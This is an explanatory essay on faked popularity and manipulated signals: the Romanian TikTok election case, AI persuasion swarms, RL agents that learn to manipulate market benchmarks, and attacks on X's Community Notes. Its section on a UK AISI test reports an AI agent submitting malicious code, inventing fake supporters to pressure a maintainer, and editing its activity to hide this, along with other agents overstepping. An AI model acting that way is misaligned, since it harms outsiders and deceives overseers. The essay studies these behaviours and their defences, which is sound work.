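Romanian intelligence blamed Russia, and the European Commission spoke of "serious indications" of foreign interference, but the evidence in Peșchir's case mostly points to people inside Romania. According to Buciu, the file describes how a TikTok campaign for a rival candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, ended up supporting Georgescu. A campaign that never names its candidate would be particularly easy to take over, because others only have to name someone else in the comments.

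The two explanations can both be true, since a foreign network could have amplified a campaign that Romanians started. But proof that a Romanian businessman paid influencers doesn't show that Russia directed him. It is also unclear how much Georgescu himself knew. Pricop (2026), in *Stenograme din dosarul finanțatorului campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu*, reports a message from the candidate's account in which the sender said they were deleting the conversation and advised Peșchir to do the same. If the message is authentic, somebody close to the campaign knew about Peșchir and wanted to hide it, but that could have been an assistant running the account rather than Georgescu.

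Georgescu is also on trial with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others, accused of actions against the constitutional order. Romania's High Court cleared the trial to go ahead in August 2026 (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). The case concerns an alleged attempted coup, so a conviction would not show who ran the TikTok accounts.

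It is even harder to establish whether the promotion changed the result. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, so the manipulation would have to account for roughly one in six of his votes to have put him in the runoff. That is a lot for fake accounts to have supplied, but not impossible for a candidate most people had only just heard of. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know who saw the promoted videos and how similar people who did not see them voted. TikTok has data on who saw the videos, but the secret ballot hides much of the information about how individuals voted.

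Even with perfect data, people could disagree about what counts as a manipulated vote. Some voters probably discovered Georgescu through artificially promoted videos, listened to him and liked what he said. The manipulation caused those votes in the sense that they would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but the voters chose him for their own reasons. Similarly, the inverted music chart used false popularity to get people to listen to songs, which some of them then downloaded.

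### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections. The European Commission can fine a platform that breaks the law up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In early December 2024 it ordered TikTok to preserve data about the Romanian election, and on 17 December it opened formal proceedings. Reuters' *EU opens investigation into TikTok over election interference* (2024) reports that the proceedings cover political advertising, paid content and the risk that people could manipulate TikTok's recommendations.

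Nearly two years later, the Commission was still collecting evidence. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in October 2026 that other European elections could provide more evidence and that the Commission was not trying to decide who should have won. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) quotes two Romanian members of the European Parliament, Vlad Voiculescu and Dan Barna, who called the slow reaction a danger to democracy. Both had a stake in the case because their party's candidate had reached the cancelled runoff.

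Although the case has not produced a verdict, the Commission says its proceedings led TikTok to improve how it detects and labels political accounts. In May 2025, the Commission also issued preliminary findings against TikTok over its public archive of advertisements, as Lacourt (2025) describes in *European Commission preliminarily findings*. In November 2026, it issued others over the risk that the "For You" feed draws users into harmful "rabbit holes". A complete archive of advertisements would help expose undisclosed political promotion only if the people paying for it used TikTok's advertising system, and Peșchir's gifts did not go through that system.

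### Telling a fake crowd from a real one

The simplest defence against the Turkish attacks would have been to count only posts that still exist. If 400 accounts posted a phrase and deleted it before the list updated, none of those posts would count. Reddit already works roughly like this, since it ranks threads by their current votes. This rule would rarely hurt a real campaign, because most genuine trends in the Turkish data had no deletions before they reached the list.

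Elmas and colleagues also suggest lowering a trend's rank for every deleted post. That would deter attackers more than ignoring deleted posts would, but they could use it to sabotage a real campaign by posting its hashtag and deleting the posts. Ignoring deleted posts avoids this problem. Attackers could respond by leaving their posts up, but then the owners of hijacked accounts would see them, and other users could report them as spam.

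Platforms can also look for accounts that act together. The Turkish rule wrongly flagged none of the 656 genuine trends in its test, but with a sample that small, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. The rule worked so well because people rarely post random dictionary words. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) had to rely on less unusual signs. In one group, every account had the same presidential candidate's name in its username. The accounts posted identical content within five minutes of one another and linked to the same website.

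Enthusiastic volunteers could produce most of these suspicious signs. The BJP's volunteers posted identical text at an agreed time from their own accounts, and many presumably believed what they posted. Trade unions and charities also give supporters a hashtag, a time and some suggested wording. A detector that uses only timing and wording can't distinguish 400 people from one person running 400 accounts. It may also miss AI-run accounts that vary their behaviour to look independent.

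The comparison is harder on TikTok because videos can resemble one another in many ways, a problem that *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) addresses. Two videos might share a soundtrack but no images, for instance, and thousands of unconnected users use the same popular song.

The share of a detector's flags that fall on real campaigns depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake trends and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. If half of the trends are fake, as in Turkey's top five, about 99% of its flags are correct. If one trend in a hundred is fake, more than half of its flags fall on real campaigns. A platform might therefore remove flagged trends automatically in countries where fakes are common and have a person check them where fakes are rare, although human review costs more.

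A short delay would leave time for such checks. When a typical fake trend reached the Turkish list, the median age of the posts behind it was about five minutes, compared with about an hour for other trends. Twitter could have held back any topic whose posts were only minutes old and checked again half an hour later, when most attackers would have deleted their posts. Volunteers who agree to post at the same moment would also have to wait the half hour, but their posts would still be there. The delay would do more harm during an earthquake, when people need information immediately. A platform could let staff approve urgent topics by hand, though Twitter's record makes it doubtful that smaller countries would get enough attention. When it started adding explanations to trends before the 2020 election, it added them only for users in the United States.

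The most thorough solution is to remove the trending list, as Facebook did in 2018. This leaves no list to fake, and the small effect measured by Schlessinger and colleagues suggests that most topics would spread nearly as well without one. But removal most hurts people outside well-connected groups, who used the list to find topics that nobody they followed was discussing. A new protest movement without famous supporters would find it harder to reach strangers, while a party with millions of followers would be barely affected. Removing the list also wouldn't prevent the manipulation of feeds like TikTok's.

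Giving researchers access to data does not by itself restrict anyone's speech, and the Turkish study shows how useful it can be. A 1% sample was enough to uncover an attack that Twitter had failed to stop for four years, but only because the sample recorded deletions. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to data. TikTok and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, are not doing enough to provide it, according to preliminary findings in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*. The main drawback of access is the loss of privacy, particularly if researchers can see posts that people chose to delete.

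The threat of a fine could make platforms too cautious. If TikTok can lose 6% of its turnover for missing a covert network but much less for silencing real supporters, it has a reason to remove accounts it is unsure about during a campaign. Users can challenge these decisions under the Act, but winning an appeal after election day does not restore the audience a campaign lost before the vote.

A court can also cancel an election, as Romania's did, and a mistake then does far more harm. The court threw out more than nine million votes over promotion on TikTok that may not have changed who reached the runoff. But if it did, letting the result stand would have rewarded the people who arranged it. The judges had twelve days after the vote to decide, while the Commission, with access to TikTok's internal data, had still not reached a conclusion almost two years later.

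## AI agents that fake agreement or move a price on their own

Anyone who clicked on one of Turkey's fake trends found an almost empty page. AI agents could fill that page with what looks like a crowd of people arguing over details and answering questions. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, January 2026) that this will let one operator pass for a large and varied public.

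As they describe it, the agents in a swarm would keep separate personas, remember earlier exchanges, need little human oversight and work on several platforms at once.

### Why agreement is worth faking

Suppose a reader is 50% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question, then sees ten accounts all give the same answer. If the accounts belong to independent strangers who are each right 60% of the time, she should become about 98% sure of that answer. If one operator runs all ten and would have them give that answer whatever the truth, she should stay at 50%, though the comments could be identical in both cases. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of AI agents to spread one message through communities that have little else in common, so that it seems to have support on all sides. The agents could also like one another's posts, which would raise the counts that readers and ranking algorithms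 rely on.

The evidence is much better for the early steps of this argument than for the later ones:

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI writes text that people take for human writing | Many experiments, including the test in which readers couldn't pick out fake reviews |
| One operator runs many lasting personas | Real cases, one with about a hundred accounts |
| The personas coordinate and adapt with little human help | Laboratory work with AI agents, but mostly a forecast for real campaigns |
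| Detectors miss the personas because they don't behave alike | Mostly a forecast |
| People believe the agreement and change their minds | Small experiments, but a forecast for real platforms |
| The change damages elections and other institutions | A forecast |

Schroeder and colleagues call the harms to democracy "conditional claims that may materialize" and say that much depends on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

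### The sceptics' reply

The best evidence against the forecast comes from a state-backed campaign in 2016, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran fake American accounts on Twitter. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that a later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. That study, by Gregory Eady and colleagues, also found that the people who saw the most were largely strong Republicans, who needed little persuading to oppose Hillary Clinton. Users saw far more from ordinary politicians and news organisations than from the Russian accounts. In the 2025 preprint of *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder and colleagues wrote that field experiments still found "modest, if any, attitude shifts".

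They reply that human labour, blunt messages and slow revision held the Russian agency back, and that AI removes these limits. But cheaper labour doesn't guarantee attention. Suppose a campaign's posts get 1,000 views among 1,000 users, distributed as in 2016. Ten users see 70 posts each, and the other 990 average 0.3. If AI multiplies the output by ten and nothing else changes, the ten see 700 posts each and the others average three, so most of the extra views go to people who were already seeing many posts.

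In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that adding to the supply of false stories should change little, because most people don't look for them and anyone who wants them can already find more than they could ever read. They also doubted that better-written or personalised falsehoods would make much difference.

This argument is a strong reply to the fear that AI will produce more propaganda, but it is weaker against faked agreement, because people see faked agreement without looking for it, in the like count beside a post or the replies under a news story. The readers who followed false upvotes in the news-site experiment had come for the news and did not particularly want false scores.

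The 2016 result covers only one platform, and a study that finds no effect can't rule out one too small to detect but large enough to matter in a close election. Some of the harms that Schroeder and colleagues describe don't require the public to change its mind. An operator succeeds, for example, if a swarm sends a local councillor thousands of abusive messages and she resigns.

### AI-run accounts found so far

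In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a commercial operator had used Claude to run about a hundred political personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share. The operator seems to have wanted a steady presence more than viral posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but that doesn't show whether anybody changed their mind.

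That June, OpenAI described accounts, probably run from China, whose operators had used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party, and then an article claiming that the game faced a widespread backlash. This is the same trick as the fake "Because they stole" trend in Turkey. But most of the operations OpenAI described that month reached few real people, as the sceptics would predict.

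In a more worrying test, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than a thousand comments, from late 2024 to early 2025, on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Users didn't know they were arguing with AI, and some accounts invented life histories. According to a draft the team never formally published, users credited the AI accounts with changing their minds three to six times as often as they credited human commenters. However, each account argued alone, so the test is evidence about persuasion by a single AI and not about faked agreement. The forum's users have also said they are open to persuasion.

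Fake agreement can target AI systems too. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which repeats articles across hundreds of websites that attract few human visitors. The articles are probably meant for the software that collects web pages for training language models. If this works, a chatbot trained on hundreds of copies of a claim may repeat it to someone who thinks they are getting a second opinion.

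### A simulated population

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how many AI agents it takes to shift the opinion of a simulated population. The population consisted of 200 language models, each with a starting opinion and a degree of stubbornness taken from a real Reddit user's history. These simulated people discussed abortion for 50 rounds. Most of them favoured it, and the added AI agents always argued against it.

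Adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect. An effect appeared at 40 agents, a sixth of all participants, and grew at 80 and 160. If that proportion held in real life, manipulating a discussion among a million people would take 200,000 fake accounts, while a neighbourhood group with 100 active members would take 20. Small groups would be easier to manipulate for the same reason that products with few ratings are.

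With 80 agents, the size of the effect depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | Simulated people holding the agents' view at the end, without agents | With 80 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% |

He and colleagues attribute the differences to the strength of the existing consensus, which they think protected support for feminism. But in the runs without agents, 89% of the simulated people ended up in favour of capitalism and 80% in favour of feminism, so the stronger consensus was the one that gave way. A simpler possible explanation is that language models criticise capitalism more readily than feminism, whoever they are imitating. In that case, the simulation measures the models' habits more than Reddit users' habits.

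In a separate run, one agent joined 50 simulated people. When none of them could see its posts, 10.4% ended up opposed to abortion, and when all of them could, 42.9% did. That single agent had a larger effect than 80 agents had among 200 people. Few real forums have members who would change their views on abortion because of one persistent poster, which is another reason not to treat the threshold of 40 agents as an estimate for people. The effect of visibility is more plausible, because a post that a ranking algorithm shows to everyone can have more influence than dozens that nobody sees.

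The simulation is more useful for comparing defences. When the 80 agents posted only every eighth round, their effect almost disappeared, so a limit on how often accounts can post would have worked, at least until the operator added more accounts. Removing the agents after 10 rounds left the opposing share only 1 point higher at the end, while removing them after 30 left it 5.5 points higher. By then the simulated people were repeating the agents' view to one another. He and colleagues describe removal after 30 rounds as equivalent to leaving the agents in for all 50, but their main test of that added 12.5 points, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

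### Real people facing several machines

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Tianqi Song and colleagues had people discuss social issues with one, three or five chatbots that all took the same side. The content of the conversation stayed the same regardless of the number of chatbots. People who talked with several chatbots felt more pressure to agree and moved further towards the chatbots' position than people who talked with one.

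This supports the most doubtful step in the swarm argument, since the extra voices added no new arguments. Counting them as extra evidence would be correlation neglect, though some participants may have just disliked being outnumbered. The participants also knew they were talking to software. A swarm that passed for human might have more influence, or it might have less, because people can ignore strangers online more easily than a chatbot in an experiment.

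An older experiment had a different result for adults. In 2018 Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues asked people to compare the lengths of lines after three small robots had all given the same wrong answer. Children often repeated the robots' answer, but adults did not. However, the correct answer was visible on the screen, so the adults didn't need anyone else's opinion. People judging a tax plan or an unfamiliar candidate have less evidence to rely on.

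### A trading agent that learned to move a benchmark

In the campaigns and experiments above, people decided what the AI agents should promote. An agent might also distort a signal because doing so helps with another task, and researchers have seen this in simulated markets.

A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as an average price or interest rate, that contracts use to work out who owes what. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman note in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* that the data behind a benchmark often come from parties with a reason to distort it. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a market in which one trader also has an outside stake whose value depends on the benchmark. In some versions the trader used deep reinforcement learning, trying many ways of trading and coming to favour those that had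 earned the most. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), this agent was trained only to make a profit, and it learned to manipulate the benchmark.

The manipulation reduced the trader's earnings in the market but greatly increased its earnings from the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark is the average price of 100 shares traded that day, and the agent has a contract that pays $1,000 for every dollar the benchmark rises. Other traders exchange 90 shares at $100. If the agent buys ten at $105, it overpays by $50, but the average rises by 50 cents and the contract pays $500. An agent that tries enough strategies will find this one without any concept of fraud. Other traders and anyone on the opposite side of the contract lose from it.

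The traders who tried to win a side bet on Polymarket's presidential odds in September 2024 had the same incentive as the simulated agent, but they failed. In the theory of self-correcting markets, other traders recognise manipulation and profit from it. The agent had easier opponents, which followed simple "zero-intelligence" rules and could not do this. The researchers had also given the agent the outside stake. Its behaviour shows that a learning agent can start manipulating a market without being told to when manipulation is profitable, but not how often manipulation is profitable for real trading programs.

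An AI agent doesn't always need an outside stake to gain from moving a price. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which a trader could profit from the way its own trades moved the price. Their agent discovered this without being told how the market worked, even with quite limited data. It did so when prices were moderately volatile, perhaps because larger random price movements would hide the effect of its trades.

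Detection can reduce the damage even when it doesn't catch the manipulator. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes simulations by Wang and Wellman of spoofing, in which a trader misleads others with orders it doesn't intend to fill. The spoofing strategy adapted to evade each improved detector, but these adaptations made it less effective.

### Fake supporters in a British safety test

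In July 2026 an AI agent faked human support without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

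In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. After someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Fake supporters are less useful here than in product reviews because a maintainer can examine the code instead of counting the people who vouch for it. Even so, the institute warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

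The conditions of the test made this behaviour more likely. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed their training made that unnecessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't complete the task within the rules, although Mythos 5 sometimes broke the rules even with correct instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs. This rate comes from one difficult task under these settings, so it doesn't show how often the model would overstep in ordinary use.

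One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. This was far cruder than the swarms Schroeder and colleagues describe, but the agents had started to coordinate without anyone arranging it.

### What the replays found

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. To examine whether this mistake explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation for the institute in a simulation with no internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

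On a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 needed about four additions before it said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task instead, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. Adding a further section that instructed it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

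Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that these results come from "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. A simple mistake about who was real can't explain the results. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that a file meant for an AI coding assistant showed that he was simulated, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. They listed 15 such bad arguments, all supporting the conclusion that he was simulated. Ordinary confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

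They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports higher rates for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model correctly noted in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account, rather than the harm it would do. Such obstacles may therefore have prevented some attacks that its training did not.

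### What the institute and Anthropic concluded

The institute accepts that its test design partly enabled the behaviour, but it also blames the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its makers intend. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may have rewarded models for convincing themselves that whatever completes a task is acceptable. They admit that their evidence is indirect, because they lack details of how Anthropic trained the model. They also relied on its written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The Record reports one odd sign that something was wrong, when a smaller model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning refused to continue and output that it would not help with plans involving social engineering.

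Anthropic's first public response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), stressed the need to discuss how to test capable agents safely. By October it was more critical of its model, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Anthropic had also studied separate incidents in its own tests and found the same bias towards treating targets as simulated. In one of them, its monitoring system would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

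Newer Claude models attacked much less often in the simulations, and Opus 5.5 never did. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the difference. The institute's own data can't settle the question. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often. If they behaved well because they suspected a test, they might behave worse when they don't suspect one.

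### What the two agents were after

Each agent distorted a signal because that helped with a goal it already had. The trading agent's goal was profit, and it moved the benchmark that determined its contract's payout. Mythos 5's goal was to retrieve a piece of data, and it invented supporters because it had to get past a maintainer to reach the data.

Neither of them was trying to change public opinion. The simulated market had no public, and the benchmark was only used to calculate a payment. Mythos 5 did try to change one person's opinion of one piece of code. Fake supporters would have been no use to it if a program, rather than a person, had approved changes. An agent with political aims of its own would try to sway people even when its task gave it no reason to, but neither study tested for that.

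But an agent doesn't need political aims to distort a public number. If a seller asks it only to increase sales, it might use fake reviews. The two results make this more plausible but don't show how often it would happen. For the trading agent, the obvious fix is to remove the outside stake or stop counting gains from the benchmark as profit. A seller can't remove the connection between reviews and sales, so she has to forbid fake reviews explicitly and check what the agent does. Forbidding them may not be enough, since Mythos 5 ignored a direct order not to attack in three of 25 replays.

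## Community Notes and identity checks as defences

Fake supporters are useful only where more support means more influence, as it does for most of the public numbers described so far. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, is designed to work differently. Volunteers write short notes about posts they find misleading, usually with links to sources. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays the note under the post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

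When the system began in January 2021, X displayed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies showing that contributors split into political camps and favoured notes from their own side. X then switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which favours notes that both camps rate as helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since launched similar systems, and Meta dropped its professional fact-checkers in the United States.

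### How the score works

The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It models each rating as

g + l + q + v × w

where g is the general level of ratings on the site, l is the rater's leniency, q is the note's quality, v is the rater's viewpoint and w is the note's viewpoint. Viewpoints can be positive or negative. If the rater's and the note's have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating.

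X displays a note only if its q is above a threshold, usually 0.40 (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Gaming Consensus*). The note's viewpoint score must also be between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*).

X doesn't ask raters about their politics. The algorithm estimates all the values together by finding those that best fit people's ratings, and the resulting viewpoint scale mostly matches political left and right. The algorithm also penalises values far from zero, and the penalty on q is five times as heavy as the one on w. So if either quality or viewpoint could explain a note's popularity, the algorithm attributes most of it to viewpoint.

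Suppose g is 0.17, its value in the real data, and all raters are strong partisans of average leniency, with viewpoints of +1 or −1. If 100 raters at +1 all call a note helpful, q and w must add up to about 0.83 to explain their ratings. The penalty is smallest when w, for viewpoint, is 0.68 and q, for quality, is only 0.14. If ten raters from each side call another note helpful, viewpoint can't explain their ratings, because any w that fits one side better fits the other worse. The model therefore attributes the ratings to quality, and q is 0.55.

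| Ratings | Quality score | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 "helpful" from one side | 0.14 | No |
| 10,000 "helpful" from one side | 0.14 | No |
| 10 "helpful" from each side | 0.55 | Yes |
| 5 "helpful" from each side | 0.41 | Yes |
| 10 "helpful" from each side, 13 "not helpful" from one side | 0.39 | No |

These scores keep the raters' viewpoints fixed, whereas the real algorithm re-estimates them as ratings arrive. X bases its penalty on the average note, so these scores use a penalty suited to a note with 69 ratings, which is roughly the average. A note with fewer ratings therefore gets a lower score, and ten unanimous ratings barely pass. Similarly, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note effectively needs ten ratings to be displayed.

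The quality threshold is less strict when the raters are moderates. If the 100 raters on one side had viewpoints of 0.4 instead of 1, the note's quality score would be 0.44, above the threshold. X still wouldn't display the note, because its own viewpoint would be about 0.87, outside the permitted range. A separate rule requiring at least four "helpful" ratings from each side would also stop it.

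New raters are a related weakness. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the algorithm treats them as neutral until they have rated enough notes, and that a neutral rater's support raises a note's quality score the most.

Community Notes is also vulnerable because it places raters on a single viewpoint scale. Investors in a cryptocurrency may come from both left and right, so if they all rate down a note that calls the coin a scam, the algorithm will count this as rejection from both sides. Adding more scales might help, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm could then reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or writing style.

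### Hiding a note

In the table, 10,000 votes from one side can't get a note displayed, but 13 can hide one that both sides had supported. This follows from the system's purpose, which is to display notes that both sides agree on, but it gives each side something close to a veto.

Truong and colleagues ran X's published Community Notes code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. Some of these raters marked down every good note that leaned a particular way and rated all others honestly. This began to affect the targeted notes when such raters made up about 5% of the total. At about 20%, X's algorithm published none of the targeted good notes, while notes leaning the other way were unaffected.

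The algorithm filters out people whose ratings too often disagree with the final outcome. This worked while saboteurs were rare. In a version where they marked down all good notes, the filter failed once they reached about 12%, because by then they were helping to decide the outcomes.

More than a million people have rated notes, so 5% of raters would be over 50,000 accounts. But the simulation spread the saboteurs at random over thousands of notes. A group that cares about one note can have all its members rate it, and needs only enough of them to outweigh the few dozen other people who rate that note. If the members rate honestly elsewhere, the filter is unlikely to remove them.

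*Get Noted* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes what looks like a real case of organised rating to remove a note. X had displayed a note correcting a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, posted by an account called Shadow of Ezra. The account's owner then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of his Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful. About a day later, the note lost its status and disappeared from public view. It is unclear how many subscribers did as he asked, and notes sometimes lose their status through ordinary ratings. But the reporters found at least 20 similar appeals on that channel and one other.

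### Imitating both sides

To get a bad note displayed, manipulators need apparent support from both sides. Selvam and colleagues studied whether they could fake this support with their own accounts. Community Notes infers an account's viewpoint only from its past ratings, so manipulators could have some accounts rate like people on the left and others like people on the right, then have all of them support the note. In a simulation using real data from January 2025, 100 fake accounts spread across most of the range between the two sides.

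The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings each recent note would need to pass the threshold. Fewer than ten would have lifted 7% of the notes with below-median scores over it, or 10.7% if the accounts could also imitate more extreme raters. None of the notes that the algorithm had already classed as unhelpful could be lifted with so few. The danger is therefore greatest for notes that are already close to passing. These can include false notes, because the score measures agreement rather than truth.

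They estimate that ten such ratings would cost $30.50. Each account needs a phone number, at about $3 a month, and each rating takes ten seconds of someone's time, worth about 5 cents. The estimate leaves out building the accounts' histories. In the simulation, each account first rated 100 notes, which would add $50 for ten accounts at 5 cents a rating. AI could do nearly all of the rating, which would cut the total from about $80 to the $30 for phone numbers.

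X responded by limiting who can affect the result. Contributors can still rate any note, but X also calculates a second score from only the ratings it requested. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note. A manipulator then has to wait for X to ask his accounts, much as he would have to wait for a pollster to select them at random. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, he would need roughly 100 times as many accounts, which would cost about $3,000.

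That 1% is only an illustration, and the researchers don't report how well the defence has worked against real attacks. Four of the seven work on Community Notes for X's parent company, and a fifth was an intern there. They also tested their attack only on the core formula. X has other safeguards, including a check for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes the same way, so reusing ten accounts on many notes would be risky. An undeserving note that did get through would attract many more ratings once X displayed it, and X might soon stop showing it as a result.

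Goyal and colleagues propose a version of the algorithm that gives more weight to people whose past ratings, after allowing for viewpoint, have matched the quality scores of notes. Using 45 million real ratings, they found that it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, and that simulated attacks moved the scores much less. But a patient manipulator could earn extra weight by spending months honestly rating notes he doesn't care about.

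### Few notes, often too late

Requiring agreement can delay notes and keep many good ones from appearing. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X had displayed only 8.3% of all notes by January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Many of the rest were presumably not good enough to display. But in most of their simulations, the algorithm also held back at least 40% of the good notes, even when every rater was honest.

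The delay matters because posts spread quickly. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), by ISD, a research group that studies online disinformation, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a study in which notes cut reposts by nearly half, but usually appeared after the post had reached about 80% of its audience. A note that halves the remaining spread prevents only about a tenth of the total.

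*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute using more recent data, from September 2025 to March 2026, found that notes that got a verdict typically did so in about six hours. R Street measured from when the note was written, while ISD measured from when the post appeared, so the figures don't show that the system has become more than twice as fast.

Notes on divisive subjects are the least likely to be shown. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) examined 1.9 million notes, using data on the politics of 13 countries, and their title states their conclusion: *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. A true note on a partisan question can fail because one side dislikes it, just as propaganda can. The bridging rule therefore protects readers least during elections, when others have the most reason to manipulate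 them.

R Street found that X displayed 15.8% of political notes written by AI but only 5.7% of those written by people. This suggests that more neutral wording or better sources could help some true notes win over both sides. However, AI and human writers did not choose the same posts, which may explain part of the gap.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, which it labels as AI-written. People still do all the rating. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, one program run by X's staff, the Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X displayed. The number of notes X displays each day rose by 86% in the program's first year. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, another X feature, in which X's AI model Grok drafts notes and contributors improve them through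 ratings and suggestions.

Whether AI writes better notes than people depends on how the two are compared. R Street found that X displayed 18% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Li and Bakker (2026) found the reverse in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They ran their own AI writer for three months, and X displayed 13% of its notes and 18% of human notes on the same posts. Their AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and got fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. The AI's advantage was largest among centrist raters and smaller among those on the right.

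Raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one. Some corrected jokes. That wastes volunteers' time but misleads nobody.

A bigger worry is that one program now writes half of the notes readers see. Agreement between left and right protects readers from a partisan slant, but not from an error that sounds plausible to both sides. X trained this program, the Community Writer, on what people had found helpful, which is not always what was true. A study of human-written notes on Covid vaccines found 97% accurate, but it predates the AI writers. If the program has a blind spot, the same mistake may appear in hundreds of notes. Competitors could help catch such mistakes, but X's terms forbid outsiders from using its data to train a foundation model, while X itself used Community Notes data to train a version of Grok that writes notes.

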